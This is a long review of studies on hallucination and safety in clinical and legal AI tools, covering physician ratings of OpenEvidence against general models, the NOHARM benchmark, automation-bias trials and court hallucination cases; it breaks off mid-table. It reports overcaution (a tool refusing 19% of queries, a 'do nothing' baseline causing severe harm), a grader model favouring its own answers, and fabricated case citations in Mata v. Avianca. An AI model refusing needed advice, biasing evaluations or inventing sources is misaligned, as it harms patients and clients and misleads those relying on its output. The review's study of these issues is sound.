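Researchers disagree about whether specialised clinical tools are safer than general-purpose models. In two comparisons from June 2026, physicians rated answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. They preferred general-purpose models in one comparison and a specialised tool, OpenEvidence, in the other. Neither comparison can show which systems hallucinate less.

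### The Nature Medicine study

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising, while UpToDate Expert AI costs an individual about $699 a year. The study, which appeared in Nature Medicine on June 12, had three stages:

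1. 500 exam questions from MedQA, a public set in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
2. 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's public collection of health conversations, which three AI models graded against doctors' criteria.
3. 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of GPT during patient care.

For the third stage, the team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. The scores for the first two stages come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

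| System | Exam questions | HealthBench | Real queries (average, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The first two stages are weak evidence. Both sets of questions are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen them in training. OpenAI created HealthBench, and OpenAI's model did best on it. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that an OpenAI model was the only grader in the first draft. After a reviewer objected, the team switched to a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the same three models were also being tested. The team also tested the clinical tools on these questions between September and November 2025, but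 tested the general-purpose models in February 2026.

The team added the third stage because the same reviewer had criticised the lack of any blinded evaluation by physicians, and it now treats the physicians' ratings as its main evidence. Twelve US physicians took part, and each answer received ratings from three of them for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. All 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Two raters' scores for the same answer were usually within a point of each other, while the gap between the best and worst average scores was less than half a point.

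OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84. The researchers also sorted raters' comments on low-scoring answers. For OpenEvidence, they counted 15 complaints about incomplete content, 13 about disorganised answers and 12 about missing safety information, but only four about factual errors and two about hallucinations or unsupported claims. Comments were optional, so these counts aren't error rates, but they suggest that OpenEvidence lost points mainly for what it left out and how it wrote, and much less for false statements.

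UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models. Its average score therefore depends heavily on how the raters scored refusals. If each refusal got the lowest score, 1, its other answers averaged about 3.68, higher than Gemini's overall score. Frequent refusals may irritate doctors, but they don't add false information, such as a wrong dose, to a patient's chart.

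### What 100 queries can and cannot detect

The raters also marked answers that contained harmful content or a hallucination. Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant difference between the six systems on either measure (P = 0.55 for harm and P = 0.42 for hallucination). The test had almost no chance of detecting a realistic difference, so this result is not evidence that the systems are equally safe.

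Cochran's Q was 4.00 for harm and 5.00 for hallucination. The test would give exactly those values if the raters had flagged two harmful answers and one hallucinated answer among all 600, although some larger counts would also fit. With so few events, the test could not have distinguished any system from the others.

If one tool hallucinates in 1% of answers and another in 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 queries per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 queries per tool, the tester can expect to detect only a gap as wide as 1% versus 10%. By the rule of three, a tool with no hallucinations in 100 answers could still have a true rate of up to 3%.

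The same 100 queries were enough to establish a difference in average quality ratings, because every answer contributes a score, but not enough to establish a difference in hallucination. The study also didn't assess the quality of citations, so the raters could easily have missed misgrounding.

### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and a public apology, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). It objected, among other things, that the general-purpose models had already been exposed to the benchmark questions. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes a LinkedIn post by the company describing what happens when other models are given common benchmark questions. The objection is serious for MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the hospital's queries, which had never been public.

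OpenEvidence also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the researchers had asked for access to its software to power their own medical AI, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal requires. Blinding protects the ratings from such a conflict, but not the choice of questions or the set-up of the tools.

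The team sent questions to the general-purpose models through an API (a connection through which other software can send questions), but used the clinical tools' websites because those tools offered no API. "We had to manually sit there and enter every single query," Oermann says in *Daily News Clip* (2026). A website may add hidden instructions or shorten an answer. A reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format, but the team declined because doctors see those features in practice.

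UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others couldn't reproduce the test. The complaint is fair, since the researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions but not all 100.

### The study that found the reverse

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. Typical questions were whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy and what size separates a lung nodule from a mass. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians chose between two answers to a question in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

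The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost, in percentage points:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 |

The physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%.

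These preferences don't provide an error rate, because physicians can prefer one answer when both contain hallucinations or when neither does. The physicians also had little opportunity to catch misgrounding. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read two answers and judge them on five criteria, let alone open the sources. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in source quality, although the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations. Its lead on that measure grew to 59 points among those who did see citations, but the citations may also have revealed which system wrote the answer.

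OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection and paid the physicians who took part. Four days after the Nature Medicine study appeared, it began emailing 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. The statistician did the analysis without knowing which system was which, and none of the study's authors is affiliated with the company. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers for accuracy, though by a smaller margin than account holders (22.6 points against 33.8).

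### Why the two studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 from a hospital's internal GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with no reported matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Date of the answers to real questions | February 2026 | June 2026 |
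| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API |
| Alleged or declared interest | A rival product, according to OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders |
| Highest rated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from the same kind of system that won. Doctors may take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who researches medical AI, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, each study tested its winner on the kind of question that doctors already thought it handled well.

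That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. AI graders in the Nature Medicine study scored OpenEvidence at least 14 points below every general-purpose model on HealthBench, while the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence's answers on a sample of HealthBench questions. The grading, the version of the tool or the way researchers accessed it must have mattered too.

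The grading is a plausible cause of the difference in results. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but not on how the others ranked, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Changes to OpenEvidence in the roughly four months between the two rounds of real questions could also have contributed. Improvements in the general-purpose models can't explain why OpenEvidence did better in June.

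A newer benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), suggests that the best system depends on the step in the doctor's work. Of the ten systems tested, OpenEvidence scored highest on clinical calculation and on applying evidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on the final recommendation. Baichuan-M4 was best at matching evidence to a case and worst at recommendations. Scores for clinical safety barely differed, ranging from 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1. The best score for recommendations was only 0.25.

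### NOHARM: harm from bad advice and missing advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked how badly a patient could be hurt if a doctor followed an AI system's plan as written. They started from 100 real Stanford consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. The cases cover ten specialties, including cardiology and dermatology.

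For each case, the team listed tests, drugs, referrals and other steps that a doctor might consider, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every step from 1 to 9. The rating determines which mistake is possible and how much it counts:

| Rating | Mistake | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the step out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the step out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the step out | Mild | 1 |
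| 4 to 6 | None, since the benefit is uncertain | – | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the step | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the step | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the step | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Software then matches a system's answer to the list and calculates two weighted shares. Recall is the share of the appropriate steps that the answer covers, and precision is the share of its recommendations that are appropriate. The main score, called F1, combines them:

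F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has one step rated 9, two rated 8 and two rated 7, with a total weight of 42. A plan that omits only the step rated 9 contains no bad advice, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is 18/42, or 43%, and its F1 is 60%. A plan that covers all five steps and adds one moderately harmful drug has a recall of 100%, a precision of 42/50, or 84%, and an F1 of 91%. The scoring therefore penalises a dangerous omission more than a moderately harmful addition.

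In one real case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving it more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

### Omissions and the "do nothing" baseline

The first results, from 2025, covered 31 models. Between about 9% and 22% of cases contained at least one severe error, depending on the model. Omissions made up half of all harmful errors and 77% of severe ones. In the 2026 results, which include newer models, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

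Hallucination rates miss most of these severe errors. But NOHARM doesn't check citations, so a system could invent a study to support the right drug without losing a point.

The team also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing. In the 2026 results, this baseline could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. Refusing to answer can therefore harm patients, at least when nobody else gives the advice. But the baseline should be easy to beat, because in all 100 cases a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist, so some action was usually necessary. In the 2025 results, the two worst models made a larger number of severe errors than the baseline, about 40 against 29, although the errors fell in fewer cases.

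Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that specialised clinical tools outperformed the leading general-purpose models on F1. Some of the advantage seems to come from the vendors' hidden instructions. The general-purpose models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while the clinical tools tended to do better without that request. A hospital could probably get part of the benefit by giving a general-purpose model good instructions. The clinical tools were also more robust to changes in case details that shouldn't have affected the advice.

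The software that grades the answers often counts a step as omitted when a plan implies it without stating it, which inflates the harm rates for readers who would have understood. On a sample of 1,410 labels, its verdicts otherwise agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

A second model can catch some errors. In the 2026 tests, the benefit depended on a strong model doing the final review, and models improved other models' plans more than their own. Adding a weak reviewer could make a plan worse.

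### Doctors with and without an assistant

NOHARM also includes a randomised trial with 101 practising physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet searches and medical references, but no AI.
- **AI-assisted:** the same task with a chat window for GPT-5.4.
- **Any resource:** whatever the physician wanted, including commercial clinical tools.

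The order varied between physicians, and the same software scored all 606 plans. Access to AI significantly improved the scores. Wu and colleagues compared the conditions as assigned, whether or not physicians used the assistant, so the result doesn't depend on which physicians chose to.

Many physicians barely used the assistant. Only 72 sent it any messages, and they averaged 1.8 per case. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate step that the physician left out of the plan, and physicians also thought of steps that the model had missed. If physicians had added all of the assistant's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's.

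That combination is hypothetical, and it leaves out the time a doctor would need to read and judge every suggestion. The trial measured written plans for cases based on past patients, so it can't show whether anyone's health would have improved. The assistant's answers also contained no planted false statements, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors would have caught a hallucination.

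### How vendors describe NOHARM

Three vendors announced good news from the 2026 results within two weeks. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*, wrote that his company's tool, Doximity Ask, had beaten OpenEvidence and the leading general-purpose models, but gave no scores. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians had chosen its tool most often. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed first place for its tool, LiSA, with an F1 of 86.15%. All three can be right, but each leaves out something that a buyer should know:

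| Claim | What the paper adds |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS: LiSA had the lowest rate of severe errors, 2.9% of cases | The four clinical tools did not differ significantly in severe errors |
| Mullie: NOHARM uses 1,100 clinical scenarios | There are 100 cases, each with ten altered versions |
| OpenEvidence: physicians chose it more than all other external chatbots combined | This measures popularity in one part of the trial, not safety |
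| AMBOSS: clinicians who use high-quality AI support do better | The trial's own assistant was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model |

A rate of 2.9% corresponds to about three of the 100 underlying cases, so a few different verdicts could change the ranking. The evidence supports choosing one of these clinical tools over an unprompted general-purpose model for this kind of consultation, but not choosing between the clinical tools based on their severe-error rates.

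### References and triage

Two narrower studies looked at OpenEvidence alone. One audited 4,979 references in its answers and confirmed none as fabricated. If the references were independent, that would put the fabrication rate below about 0.06%, though references in the same answer probably aren't independent. The audit didn't test whether the cited papers supported the claims, so it provides no evidence about misgrounding.

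Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test of Triage*, examined how urgently OpenEvidence says patients need care and found that it tends to err towards caution. An earlier benchmark had found that ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. Overestimating and underestimating urgency are both errors of judgment, not hallucinations. Unnecessary trips to an emergency department cost money and lengthen the wait for others, but sending someone home with a heart attack is much worse.

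### AI-written clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues measured hallucination in AI-written notes more directly, by having doctors check them against transcripts of the consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or about 191. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucinated sentence if errors were independent. A doctor who signs 20 such notes a day could expect several hallucinated sentences to need correcting.

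The figure is an average over 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, not the rate of a finished product. Asgari and colleagues changed the prompts and workflows and brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. Those studies covered other consultations, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same patients would be. The results do show that two scribes built on the same model can have quite different error rates.

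The harm from a single false sentence also depends on the field. Suhas and colleagues, who cite the 1.47% rate in a paper on mental health chatbots, give the example of a false claim that post-traumatic stress disorder typically resolves within two weeks without treatment. A patient who believed it might never seek care.

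## Experiments on how well professionals catch AI errors

A false statement in a brief or clinical note usually does harm only if the professional reviewing it misses the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI systems in use and found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. Researchers can test how well professionals catch errors by inserting known ones into AI advice and counting how often professionals follow the incorrect advice.

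### Doctors who get wrong advice

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, ordinary references or both. Half of them, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors then graded the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing who had received what. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives these results:

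| | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages cover all six patients, but the advice contained planted errors for only three. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. Participants did not have to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

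All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it isn't enough. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it is, based on a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

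Experience helps somewhat. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, next to ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists chose the right rating:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
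|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the AI product was fictitious, and its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. Few hospitals would keep using a product with that error rate.

Results were much better in a trial that used a real tool and its natural errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and only 12 of those 120 met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those samples wrong without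 AI too.

All of these experiments used wrong diagnoses or ratings, and participants could see the evidence they needed to reject them. But to catch an invented sentence in an AI scribe's note, a doctor has to remember what the patient said, perhaps at the end of a day with 20 other patients. The trials show that professionals often defer to a machine, but the percentages may not apply to hallucinations in notes or briefs.

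### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran an experiment that was closer to how doctors use an AI tool built for their field. They built a retrieval-based assistant for dermatology and recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

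Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with the assistant depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the assistant | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
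| Assistant wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was worthwhile. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a source supporting the assistant's answer, the assistant was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. Physicians who found no support were very good at resisting wrong answers. The dangerous cases were those where physicians looked at the source, thought it backed the assistant and gave up a correct answer. A rule that doctors must open every source wouldn't have prevented these errors, because these doctors had already done so.

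The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more likely to see support in an ambiguous passage, in which case that doubt, rather than the citation, explains part of the difference.

### Law students with and without AI

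The main legal trial planted no errors. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, measured the finished work, after the students had done whatever checking they chose to do. In October 2024, 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer gets, such as a client email, a legal memo and a nondisclosure agreement. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool from vLex, and two with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The graders didn't know which was which. These results come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*:

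| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Gain in quality, in four of the six tasks | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent AI made it less accurate in one task. This is a problem for a supervising partner, who may take a well-organised memo as a sign of careful research.

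vLex's press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), announced that Vincent AI produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans. The difference is one hallucination in up to 254 assignments per condition, which is no evidence of anything. The abstract of the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* more sensibly describes the two amounts as roughly the same. Even the gap between 3 and 11 is only suggestive. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinate and each error were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time.

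The counts also don't measure how well the students caught errors. If o1-preview's drafts contained 11 hallucinations, the students caught none, and if the drafts contained 110, they caught 90%. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have had to grade the raw drafts too.

A later Minnesota trial with about 100 law students gives some idea of how people judge AI edits. One group could use AI to write a first memo summarising the law. Both groups then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the law to a client's problem, and revised it with AI. Students with weak drafts often improved them. Some with strong drafts made them worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*.

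### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In most of the planted-error experiments, a third to a half of the advice was wrong. A good specialized tool is wrong far less often, which should make each error harder to catch. People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. Searchers do even worse when targets are very rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

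One explanation is that searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and stop looking too soon. In some laboratory tasks, people who were allowed to correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, so they had at least partly noticed those targets.

It is uncertain whether rarity also makes targets harder to spot in text. According to Kaspersky, Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students sort emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried malware, and the students were worse at spotting the malicious ones when they were rarer. But a later attempt to replicate this with real phishing emails found no significant difference in miss rates whether phishing emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total.

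How well professionals catch AI errors probably depends on how they check. A doctor who skims a note for anything odd is doing something like a visual search, and can stop too soon. A lawyer who opens every cited case doesn't have to notice something odd first. The lawyer can still read the tenth case less carefully after nine good ones, but a checklist at least ensures that they open it.

### When a tool's error rate falls tenfold

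Suppose a law firm produces 1,000 briefs with a tool that puts a serious error into 10% of its drafts, and its lawyers catch 90% of them. The firm then switches to a tool that makes a tenth as many errors. The result depends on how much less the lawyers catch:

| | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New tool, equally good checking | 10 | 90% | 1 |
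| New tool, worse checking | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| New tool, much worse checking | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| New tool, no checking | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The new tool can't increase the number of missed errors here, because the lawyers already missed ten of the old tool's errors and the new tool makes only ten. In general, the number rises only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows more than tenfold, which can happen at a very careful firm. If its lawyers missed 4% of the old tool's 100 errors and half of the new tool's ten, the number missed would rise from four to five. For most firms, the more likely problem is that a tool with 90% fewer errors reduces the errors in filed briefs by much less than 90%.

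Reviewers may also check less on purpose, and for good reason. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs checking time against the cost of a missed error. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let R be the time needed to repair an error and c the time lost if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only when the tool's error rate is above κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The model gives these results for three error rates:

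| Tool's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 0.1% |

Cutting the tool's error rate from 10% to 1% saves the worker more than 11 minutes per draft but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the tool becomes so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. The worker in this model isn't careless, so a firm that wants fewer missed errors has to make checking faster or increase the penalty for missing one, for instance through its own disciplinary measures.

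The model assumes that the worker knows the tool's error rate. If the rate is 10% but the worker believes it is 1%, they will check each draft for 0.8 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but counting the time spent dealing with the extra errors turns this into a loss of 33.5 minutes. This is a good reason to be suspicious of vendor error rates measured on easy questions, because customers may use them to decide how long to check.

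Lijo tested the prediction on short briefs with figures from companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The reviewers were AI models, not people. When the prompt gave the drafting model's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of a brief's nine figures, and a wrong one got through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change.

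None of the trials with human participants described here involved bank analysts, auditors or compliance staff. Lijo's experiment uses the kind of documents they handle, but it doesn't directly test how people would check them. Staff who reconcile figures for a living may be better at checking them than doctors are at rejecting a plausible diagnosis. But they may also be more used to figures that turn out to be right, which could make them less likely to notice errors.

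### Aids to review

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

This suggests that a clinic that plants errors to test its doctors should tell them straight away which ones they missed. It should also vary the errors, because in later experiments where people searched for rare letters, practice on one target mainly helped them find that target. Doctors who practise spotting invented examinations might get no better at spotting wrong doses. Searching in pairs also failed, so firms may be wrong to expect a second reviewer to solve the problem. However, those pairs worked together, and two independent reviews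 might do better.

Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. In another experiment, 36 people who supervised a coding agent missed silent defects but still felt confident, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to expose those defects. The legal equivalent would be to confirm that every cited case exists when the error is a misread holding.

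Explanations of an AI's output don't reliably help professionals catch its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that pictures showing what had influenced the AI didn't remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which found that explanations made physicians agree more with the displayed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

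Highlighting the passages where a model has low confidence could save time, but only if the errors are in those passages. Models also make errors with high confidence, and a reader who has learned to look for highlighted text may skip the rest. Farzi and colleagues' prototype for deposition summaries, which lists missing facts and flags unsupported claims, is more promising. They argue that pointing out a flaw isn't enough if the lawyer still has to search the transcript for the correction, so the prototype suggests one. Whether lawyers catch more errors with it remains to be tested.

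Professionals could also record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't shape their first thoughts. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second, according to *AI Consilium*. Answering first clearly doesn't solve the problem, since the participants in Chanda and colleagues' study all did so and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the assistant wrongly disagreed. No group saw the assistant's answer first, so we don't know whether they would otherwise have given up more. Recording the first answer also lets the hospital see when a doctor changed course because of the AI, and those are good cases for a colleague to review.

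A second AI can check every sentence, but it can miss the same errors as the first. In Wu and colleagues' NOHARM tests, a weak reviewing model could make a plan worse. Instructions also matter. In Lijo's experiment, the same reviewer was excellent or poor depending on one number in its prompt, so a vendor that tells its checking model that drafts are nearly always right may be making the check ineffective.

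### Would liability make people check harder?

Participants in an experiment can't lose a licence or be sued over a fictitious patient, so they may check less than they would at work. A law student, for example, may well let through an invented case that a lawyer facing sanctions would have looked up. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The users it describes adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority output unchecked but wouldn't use the AI's answer directly when the stakes were high.

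The same users checked less after the AI had succeeded repeatedly, and some didn't notice at the time that their attention had slipped, a kind of lapse that liability can do little to prevent. Researchers at the University of Wollongong describe a similar "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but come to trust polished answers too much, according to LSJ's *The sirens song of GenAI*.

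Radiologists are a useful comparison because they are liable for what they miss. Studies suggest that they miss 20% to 30% of cancers in breast screening, where only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. In *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* (Scientific American), a researcher estimates that about half of those misses may be due to the rarity of cancer, not to bad images or carelessness. He doubts that people can overcome this effect by reminding themselves that the task is important.

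Checking is also easier in some ways in an experiment than at work. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per patient, with no phone calls or waiting room. Many participants will also suspect that the advice contains traps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a real consultation is still gathering information when the AI makes its suggestion.

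Liability probably affects whether professionals check AI output more than how well they check it. A lawyer who fears sanctions has good reason to run each citation through a citator. That fear helps much less when a source seems to say what the tool claims but doesn't, the kind of error that most of the dermatologists who encountered it missed.

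## Errors found in use, in court records and audits

Court records and audits both reveal errors made in real work. Court records include only the errors that somebody caught, while audits can also give an error rate.

### Mata v. Avianca and the count since

According to UNC Law Library, the first high-profile case was Mata v. Avianca. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers who had cited them stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for defending the fake cases.

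That summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database that Charlotin keeps. The database also lists a few earlier decisions. In one, from April 2023, Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that contained a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT.

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that such cases had until then turned up two or three times a month. The table combines the database's own count for May 2026 with counts from *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), a blog post named after the database; MPR News (2025); Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data; and Robert (2026).

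| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
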